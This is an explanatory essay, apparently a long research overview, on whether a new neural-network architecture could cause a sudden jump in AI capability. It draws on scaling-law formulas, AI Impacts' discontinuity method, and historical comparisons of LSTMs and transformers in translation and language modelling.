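# Whether a new architecture could cause a sudden jump in AI capability

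## What counts as a new architecture and what counts as a jump

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. A network's architecture is its design. Nearly every leading language model since about 2018 has used some version of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Capability has risen quickly over those years, mostly along fairly regular trends. Forecasters and safety researchers disagree about whether another new architecture could push it abruptly above trend. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because people use "architecture" for almost any technical advance and "jump" for several different shapes on a graph.

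### The architecture and everything around it

An architecture specifies which operations a network applies and how they connect. Before the transformer, the leading design for language modelling was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text one step at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which lets every position in the text draw directly on every earlier one. Both designs can train on the same text with the same objective, but they carry information through the text differently. For the 5th word to influence the prediction after the 500th, an LSTM has to preserve it through 495 updates of the memory, while a transformer can look it up in one step.

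Smaller design changes also count as architectural. A mixture-of-experts transformer sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only some of its parameters. A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times for each token. There is no agreed line between a modified transformer and a new architecture. Where one draws it may not matter much, because a small change could in principle raise capability more than a complete redesign.

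When people talk about breakthroughs, they often confuse architecture with four other ingredients. The data is the text, code and images that the network learns from. The optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into small changes to the parameters. Model size is the number of parameters; GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, with nearly the same architecture. Post-training is further training once a model can predict text, for example on human preferences or on problems whose answers a computer can check.

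Improvements from other sources are easily mistaken for improvements in architecture. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer, and scores on hard problems rose quickly afterwards. OpenAI described an advance in post-training, together with more computation when answering, though to a user this could look like a new kind of network. To credit a gain to architecture, one would want to compare two networks that differ only in design, with the same data, optimiser, training budget and post-training. Commercial releases almost never offer that comparison, because developers change several things at once and publish few details.

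### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For an ordinary transformer, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute is an input to training and does not by itself measure how good the resulting model is.

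The most direct measure of the result is pretraining loss. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, consists of predicting text. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the procedure, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token that really came next more likely. The error on one token is its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The loss is the average over a text of $T$ tokens:

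$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A lower loss is better. To compare models fairly, researchers compute the loss on text that was not in the training data. The loss is also called log-perplexity, so a loss of three bits corresponds to a perplexity of eight, the uncertainty of a guess among eight equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models on this measure, and his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) includes some of OpenAI's figures as a start. But two losses are comparable only if they were computed on the same text. OpenAI computed its figures on code from its own codebase, so nobody can compare them with another company's loss on web pages.

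Loss also doesn't directly measure whether a model can do useful things, which is what most people want to know. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But each benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum. In its data, the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on the competition problems. Progress between the two models would therefore look like a jump of 90 points on the competition problems but at most eight points on GSM8K.

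The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale; it currently combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

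Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. No model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common.

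Epoch AI likens the result to an IQ score. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in the rate of progress are meaningful. Even these depend on assumptions. A single number does not fully describe capability; for example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. Developers can also tune models for popular tests. Ten points represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale only if every benchmark follows the assumed curve, so a bend in the ECI could come partly from the tests.

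The ECI can also rise without a fall in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the ECI rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A good deal of recent progress in these models therefore came from outside pretraining, most likely from post-training.

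### Measuring a jump

The most careful attempt to define a jump comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has collected historical cases of abrupt technological progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years. It divides the gain since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

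Suppose a score has been rising 3 points a year and one release adds 12, which is four years of progress at the earlier rate. If the release came a year after the previous record, one year of that progress was expected, so the discontinuity is three years. Without this subtraction, a decade of stagnation followed by a decade's worth of catching up would count as a jump.

AI Impacts reports a jump only if it is at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, and calls it "large" only if it is at least a hundred years ahead. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was the most famous architectural breakthrough before the transformer, but it does not meet the ten-year threshold. Grace (2020), who wrote up the group's findings, puts it only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

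Ten years of progress is a very high bar for AI, however. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI of the best models has lately risen by 14 points a year, so ten years of progress would be 140 points. The first GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are 36 points apart. A step worth three or four years would be extraordinary, so it makes more sense to call a single step in AI a discontinuity if it delivers several years of progress at the earlier rate.

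Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on which trend one extrapolates. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes, the only long record available for comparison, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

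Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the metric. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), nuclear weapons are about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but show no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. The first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous advance for short messages, but it was so slow that, by Grace's estimate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Similarly, a new architecture could suddenly improve the handling of very long texts, for example, and improve almost nothing else.

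### Steps, slopes and lineages

A step is a one-time rise in level, as with the *Great Eastern*, after which nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The two can look alike in the first few data points but have very different consequences. If the score that rises 3 points a year takes a 12-point step, it is immediately 12 points above the old trend and stays there. If instead the yearly rate doubles to 6, the score is only 3 points above the old trend after a year, but it draws level with the step after four years and then keeps pulling away. The steeper slope leaves some time to prepare, which the step does not, but it ends up mattering more.

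OpenAI's loss figures contain a recent trend break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Steps and trend breaks can also happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance. AI Impacts counts the increase as 140 years of progress. At about the same time, the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. Grace concludes more generally that a new technology may bring a new rate of progress more than a jump.

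The reasoning models fit that description fairly well. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130. The earlier trend was 6 points a year, so by AI Impacts' method the discontinuity was a little under one year of progress, with a wide margin of error. The faster growth that followed raised scores much more than this initial jump. Over the next 21 months, the fitted trend for the best reasoning models rose by about 25 points, compared with 10 or 11 at the old rate.

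A change of lineage happens when the leading technology is replaced by one that descends from another line of designs. It need not be visible in a performance graph. Transatlantic cables changed from copper to optical fibre in the late 1980s, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in total bandwidth across the ocean between 1956 and 2018. One plausible reason is that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. They improve for a while in niches and laboratories and take over when they are slightly better, so the change leaves no gap in the performance record.

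That pattern fails when something prevents a new technology from competing with the old one until late in its development. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed kept improving, and Grace notes that the first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the best liner.

The prediction that something will replace the transformer is therefore separate from the prediction that capability will jump. A successor could take over with little change in measured capability, and a modest modification could, at least in principle, produce a large jump in a model that is still a transformer.

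### The two opposing views

On the gradualist view, new designs arrive as many partial improvements that add up to a smooth curve, and a real breakthrough is more likely to steepen the trend than to cause a jump. AI Impacts takes a similar position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group considers large discontinuities rare in technology generally and is not persuaded by any of the arguments for expecting one in AI, though it regards the question as open.

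On the opposing view, general intelligence may rest on a fairly simple idea that researchers have not yet found, or have found only in part. Discovering it could deliver most of the gain in one or a few steps. A developer could also run the new method at once, because the world already has a great deal of computing capacity.

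## How a better architecture moves the scaling curve

Whether a breakthrough would produce a step or a steeper trend depends partly on what it does to the relation between training compute and loss. For a fixed training recipe this relation is very regular, and a short formula fits it well:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss and $C$ is the training compute. $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible loss. The coefficient $A$ sets its size at a given compute, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line. $A$ sets its height and $\alpha$ sets its steepness.

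Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to small modern transformers and got $E = 1.9$, $A = 86.2$ and $\alpha = 0.093$, with loss measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With $10^{17}$ operations, the formula gives a loss of about 4.2. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

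The formula follows from a more detailed one, which treats the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ separately. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose work is known by the name of their model, Chinchilla, estimated it as

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Compute is about $6ND$, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Choosing the best split between model size and tokens at every budget produces the simple formula again, with an exponent of $0.34 \times 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) \approx 0.154$. That is well above 0.093, but Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Exponents are therefore a good guide for comparing architectures only within one experiment.

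### What an architecture can change

A new architecture can lower $A$, raise $\alpha$, lower $E$, or make it possible to use more compute in the first place. The usual common measure is the compute-equivalent gain $K$, the factor by which training compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs compute $C$ to reach some loss, the new one needs only $C/K$. With primes for the new method's constants,

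$$E' + A'\left(\frac{C}{K}\right)^{-\alpha'} = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose first that only $A$ changes. The floors cancel, and so do the powers of $C$, which leaves

$$K = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The formula for the gain doesn't include compute, so the gain is the same at every scale. A developer could measure it in a small experiment and expect the same factor in a large training run. Because $\alpha$ is small, a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. At $\alpha = 0.093$, a design that cuts $A$ by 10% has a gain of 3.1×.

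If the exponent changes too, compute stays in the answer:

$$K = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

When $\alpha'$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with scale. If the exponent rises from 0.067 to 0.093, the gain is proportional to $C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the old method's compute. A design like this could look unimpressive in a small test but have a gain in the hundreds in a large run.

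It is less clear that an architecture can lower the floor. Gundlach and colleagues treat $E$ as a property of the text, the same for every network. But a network that sees only the last 128 tokens has, in practice, a higher floor than one that can see a whole book, because it cannot use earlier text. A small reduction in the floor is easy to miss at low compute. If a new design lowered it by 0.05 and left the modern transformer's other constants unchanged, the gain would be 1.4× at $10^{19}$ operations and almost 6× at $5 \times 10^{26}$, assuming the fitted curve held that far. Once the new design's loss fell below the old floor, $K$ would have no finite value, because no amount of compute would let the old method match that loss.

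Finally, a new architecture might make larger training runs workable. The formula doesn't capture this because the curve describes only runs that work. Beyond some size, a network may become unstable, run out of memory or leave most of its chips idle. A design that removes the obstacle lets developers move further along the same curve, though it might show no gain in a small test at fixed compute.

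### How many years a gain is worth

A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into years of ordinary progress. If progress multiplies efficiency or effective compute by $g$ each year, a gain of $K$ is worth $t$ years, where $g^t = K$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln K}{\ln g}$$

The answer depends heavily on $g$. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress in efficiency. But developers also use more compute every year, which would lower loss even without the gain. If compute grows fourfold a year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the same gain equals 11 months of progress.

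Current rates are probably higher than that. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for efficiency gains, including those from better data and post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Together these imply that effective compute grows about 50× a year, with a range of 10× to 250× across that interval.

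| Compute-equivalent gain | Years if $g = 3$ | Years if $g = 12$ | Years if $g = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100× | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

At the fastest of these rates, a single step would need to deliver a 125,000× gain to equal three years of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while about 10×. Fast background progress therefore makes a discontinuity harder to achieve, even though a gain of a given size is just as useful.

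These conversions are rough because the efficiency estimate is very uncertain and growth rates change. Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration from OpenAI's loss figures. If they are right, any given fall in loss would correspond to far less time after February 2026 than before it.

### Do architectures change the exponent?

The early evidence suggested that they don't. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained language models at the Chinese company Baidu on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word dataset. They compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, which also read text one step at a time but update their memory differently. For each amount of data, they looked for the best model size, then measured how the loss fell as the data grew.

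Hestness and colleagues found nearly the same exponent, about 0.066, for all three designs. The four-layer LSTM was roughly 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one, but both improved at the same relative rate with more data. In speech recognition, two quite different networks also shared an exponent. The researchers concluded that better architectures lower the curve but don't steepen it, and they had found nothing that does.

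They also pointed out how valuable such a discovery would be. Halving the loss takes roughly 40,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.066, but only four times as much with an exponent of 0.5, the less optimistic of the two values that theory suggests for the best case. Moving from the first exponent to the second would be a jump by almost any definition.

However, none of the language models in these experiments was a transformer, and even the speech network that used attention was mostly LSTM layers. The experiments also measured scaling with data, while the curve above shows scaling with compute. The results are good evidence that variants of one kind of network scale alike, but weaker evidence about a change from one kind to another.

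Gundlach and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, tested that change. An earlier estimate, based on models published over time, had put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000×, and they wanted to know which inventions could account for it. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate (the size of each training update) separately for each design. The transformers included a modern design and a "retro" version, in which they replaced four components with equivalents from around 2017. The LSTM had a single layer because two layers did worse at every size.

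The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. This growth agrees with the formula for a changed exponent. On its fitted curve, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach 4.4 as to reach 5.3, so the gap should grow by a factor of $100^{0.28}$, or about 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 gives a gap of about 77×.

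If efficiency triples each year, a 77× gain equals about four years of progress. The estimate from published models was lower, at almost two years of algorithmic progress for the transformer, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

Later improvements to the transformer helped much less. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Gundlach and colleagues regard this gap as constant across scales. The exponents differ slightly, but even if that difference is real, it would widen the gap by less than a factor of three over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

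They also tested changes one at a time on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a suitable range, improved training efficiency by 87%. A newer way of encoding each token's position improved it by 44%, and a newer activation function by 17%. Different learning-rate schedules made little difference. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a gain of 3.55×, but all the changes together delivered only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts no longer fit, and the comparison would then overstate how much the modern engine contributes. Adding up the gains reported in architecture papers risks overstating their combined effect in the same way.

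### How far the result extends

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to a 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations and found a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 352×. Another 3.7× came from correcting the split between parameters and data, when the Chinchilla work replaced an influential 2020 rule that had favoured larger models trained on less text. Everything else contributed about 2.6×, including 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, a figure they took from the literature.

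If this is right, one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But the total depends heavily on the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

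Researchers also know less about how to train large LSTMs well than they do about large transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might reduce the gap or change the exponent. On the other hand, they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which are too short for a transformer to benefit much from its direct access to distant text, so the test may have understated the transformer's advantage. They also cite an independent result from 2021, in which Droppo and Elibol found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech. I am much more confident that the transformer's slope is steeper than I am in the figure of 352×.

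A steeper slope also makes progress harder to measure. Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then only trained larger transformers until 2025. The gain over the LSTM would grow every year, and a statistician could mistake this for a steady flow of new algorithms. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain of a mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as compute grows, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×.

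That constant 2× may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. The estimated advantage is 7× at $10^{22}$ operations in one paper and 20× at $10^{20}$ in the other. The estimates are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that developers can steepen the curve by modifying the transformer, without switching to a different kind of network.

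### Better models or better data

Either better architecture or better data could explain recent gains. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025, and included optimisers and training settings as well as architecture. Because the datasets differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss.

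At $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent. The comparison was between transformers, so the result excludes the change from LSTMs to transformers. It fits the finding that later refinements of the transformer added little efficiency at small scale.

The researchers warned against concluding that model research had mattered less. They thought its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable, which a comparison at $10^{19}$ operations cannot measure. They also expected careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

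### Removing the limits to scaling

Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a larger network from learning. On this account, clean scaling curves appear only after researchers have done this, and small reductions in loss at a fixed size are often a by-product.

Depth is the simplest example. During training, a correction signal travels back through every layer. If each of 100 layers multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.003% of it reaches the first layer. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Either way, the early layers learn badly. Residual connections avoid most of this by adding each layer's output to a running total, so the signal also has a direct path back.

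LSTMs have the same problem along the length of the text, because the signal has to pass back through every step. They also have to process the steps in order, which leaves chips designed for parallel work underused. Attention connects distant tokens directly and lets a transformer process all positions of a training text at once. Millidge therefore credits the transformer with making scaling possible in both length and depth.

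Other changes matter only once a network is large. Attention focuses on a few relevant tokens by giving them much higher scores than the rest, and in big models these scores can grow until training becomes unstable. A fix called QK norm rescales the quantities that produce the scores. Millidge says it has little effect on loss at small scale but is vital for stable training at large scale. Similarly, designs that store less information per token have allowed context lengths to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Byrnes thinks such changes are probably very important, but found no good way to quantify them.

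An efficiency figure may not show whether a method works at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW, a standard modern optimiser, was only 1.67 times as efficient as an older method called SGD, with almost the same scaling exponent. But they also found it nearly impossible to scale SGD to batches of more than 128 sequences, and large batches allow the work to be split across many chips. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge lists plain SGD among the methods that fail at scale and says scaling became possible with Adam, the method on which AdamW is based.

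Removing a limit does not necessarily produce a sudden jump. Millidge suspects that most limits are small inefficiencies that compound with size, rather than walls that a network hits all at once. If so, a better design's advantage over the old one would grow gradually as training runs got larger, much as it would for a design with a higher exponent.

### From small experiments to the frontier

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, fifty million times as many as the largest runs in the comparison of data and models. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponent. For a transformer with an exponent near 0.093, an error of 0.01 would change the estimated compute-equivalent gain by a factor of almost seven.

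The disagreement about exponents therefore affects how researchers can search for better architectures. Hestness and colleagues argued that they could do so on small datasets, because the relative gains should persist as models and data grow. This works if the scaling curves are parallel, but otherwise the ranking of architectures can reverse. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer, if extended to less compute, cross at around $10^{13}$ operations, and below that point the LSTM would look like the better design.

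Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a future architecture could do worse than the transformer in small-scale tests but better at large scale. Training models at several sizes and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves helps, but it can't reveal an instability that begins only in much larger networks, or an advantage that depends on texts far longer than those tested. Forethought adds that designs with steeper scaling become easier to notice as compute grows, because even a poor implementation of one eventually beats a well-tuned older design.

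## How the transformer's arrival showed up in the measurements

If transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, the transformer's lead should have been modest in the first tests and grown as developers trained larger models. Results from 2017 to 2020 fit this pattern fairly well. The transformer set new records in translation, next-word prediction and language understanding, but it was not clearly several years ahead of an established trend in any of them. Its largest effects came later, after developers had used far more compute on it and combined it with other inventions.

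### Translation

A team at Google invented the transformer for translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested it on two standard sets of news sentences, English to German and English to French, from the 2014 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

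The strongest earlier systems used recurrent networks, such as Google's LSTM-based GNMT, or convolutional networks, such as Facebook's ConvS2S. Developers often combined several separately trained networks into an ensemble, which scored higher but took several times as much compute to train.

| System | German BLEU | German training operations | French BLEU | French training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
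| GNMT, single network (September 2016) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts (January 2017) | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble (May 2017) | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base (June 2017) | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big (June 2017) | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In German, the big transformer scored 2.4 points above the best earlier single network and 2.0 points above the best ensemble. In French, the margins were only 1.2 and 0.5 points. The lead over the French ensemble is slightly uncertain, because the paper gives the transformer's French score as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its running text, and the lower score would put it behind the ensemble.

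The reduction in compute was more impressive. In French, the big transformer used about a fifth as much compute as the best single network and about a fiftieth as much as the best ensemble. In German, it used slightly more than the best single network, but the base transformer beat every earlier German system, ensembles included, with a sixth of that network's compute. These figures are rough, since Vaswani and colleagues estimated them from training times and the typical speed of each chip.

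GNMT's ensemble took about eight times as much compute as a single GNMT network and scored 1.7 points higher in German. The transformer scored 2.4 points higher than the best single network with about the same compute, a larger gain than GNMT got from the eightfold increase. This comparison overstates the transformer's advantage, because ensembles are an inefficient way to use compute.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared the compute needed to train different models to the same performance. It estimated that a transformer could match GNMT with 1/9 of GNMT's training compute, and could match Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, with 1/61 of Seq2Seq's. The second figure means the compute needed for a given translation quality halved about every six months over three years. In image recognition, the compute needed halved about every 16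 months.

By AI Impacts' method, the transformer produced a discontinuity of less than two months in the German scores. The best single-network score in German rose from 24.6 to 26.0 between September 2016 and January 2017, or by 4.3 points a year. At that rate, the transformer's further gain of 2.4 points would have taken six or seven months, and it came after five. The French scores give almost the same result.

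Including ensembles changes the answer completely. The German record had risen by only 0.06 points in the eight months before ConvS2S, so the same calculation puts the transformer about 23 years ahead of trend. But two nearly equal scores don't establish a clear trend, and the French ensembles give a discontinuity of only about five months. The translation scores therefore show no robust discontinuity in quality.

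The transformer was clearly further ahead of trend in efficiency than in translation quality. Dividing the 61× gain since 2014 by the 9× gain over GNMT suggests that efficiency had been improving by about 2.6× a year before the transformer. At that rate, a ninefold gain in one year would be a little over a year ahead of trend. The calculation is crude because the two figures refer to different levels of translation quality, but the lead was probably shorter than the several years that a discontinuity requires.

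Translation quality did not start to rise faster afterwards either. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported scores of 29.3 in German and 43.2 in French for the big transformer, gains of 0.9 and 1.4 points over 2017. Training time for the German model changed far more, from three and a half days on one machine to 85 minutes on 16 machines.

### Next-word prediction

The two main word-level tests of language modelling were the One Billion Word benchmark and WikiText-103. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first. Its sentences are in shuffled order, so a model can use only the earlier words of the same sentence to predict the next word. WikiText-103 contains about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles in their original order, so a model can also use earlier paragraphs.

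The transformer set no record on either test in its first fifteen months. In March 2018, Merity, Keskar and Socher argued in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that well-tuned recurrent networks could beat more complicated designs. Their network set a record perplexity of 33.0 on WikiText-103 after twelve hours of training on one chip.

The table lists the main results for single networks. These perplexities are per word, and lower is better.

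| Date | Network | One Billion Word | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Recurrent network with word-sequence features | 51.3 | |
| February 2016 | LSTM | 30.0 | |
| December 2016 | Convolutional network | 31.9 | 37.2 |
| January 2017 | LSTM with mixture of experts | 28.0 | |
| March 2018 | Recurrent network of Merity and colleagues | | 33.0 |
| March 2018 | LSTM with added memory | | 29.2 |
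| September 2018 | Transformer | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 21.8 | 18.3 |

The biggest improvement on the One Billion Word benchmark came from LSTMs. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered the best single-network perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, a drop in loss of 0.77 bits per word, with a twentieth of the previous record-holder's parameters. The first transformer to set a record, in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018), cut the loss by 0.28 bits per word. It scored only slightly better than a 2016 ensemble of LSTMs, which had a perplexity of 23.7.

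Between December 2013 and January 2017, the single-network loss fell by about 0.28 bits a year. The transformer's improvement equaled one year of progress at that rate, but it came twenty months after the previous record, so it was behind the trend. If the trend starts with the 2016 LSTM, the earlier rate was only 0.11 bits a year, and the transformer was just under a year ahead of it. Neither result is close to a discontinuity of several years.

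The clearest jump was on WikiText-103, where Baevski and Auli lowered the perplexity from 29.2 to 18.7, a drop of 0.64 bits. Earlier records had improved by 0.28 bits a year, so this was 2.3 years of progress at the previous rate. It came six months after the previous record, which makes the discontinuity about 1.8 years. However, the earlier trend covers only fifteen months.

But some of this gain had other causes. Baevski and Auli also trained a transformer with ordinary word representations and a window of 512 words, which reached a perplexity of 24.9. Using fewer parameters for rare words lowered this to 20.5, and lengthening the window to 3,072 words lowered it to 18.7. By this breakdown, the plain transformer contributed 0.23 of the 0.64 bits, which would have put it about four months ahead of trend.

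This probably understates the architecture's contribution, because a transformer can make better use of a longer window than an LSTM can. That would also help explain why the transformer's lead was so much larger on WikiText-103 than on shuffled sentences.

Transformer-XL, which stores results from the previous stretch of text so that it can look back further, improved the records only slightly. *GNN-LM* (2021), which lists Transformer-XL's scores, introduced another transformer-based system that reached a perplexity of 14.8 on WikiText-103 in October 2021. From September 2018 until then, the best loss for models trained only on this dataset fell by about 0.11 bits a year, less than half the rate before the transformer.

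Larger models with more data improved much faster. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) cites a transformer with eight billion parameters that scored 10.7 after training on 170 gigabytes of text. Its loss was 0.77 bits below Transformer-XL's, a bigger drop than Baevski and Auli had achieved, and it came within the same year. The larger network and the extra text both contributed, and the comparison does not separate their effects. But the contrast with the slow progress on a fixed dataset suggests that the transformer's main advantage was what developers could do with it at larger scale.

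### Language understanding

GLUE, a benchmark from April 2018, averages the scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on it rose quickly as three new methods appeared within eight months:

- ELMo, from February 2018, was a pair of LSTMs that had learned to predict words in ordinary text. Other networks used its internal representations as their input.
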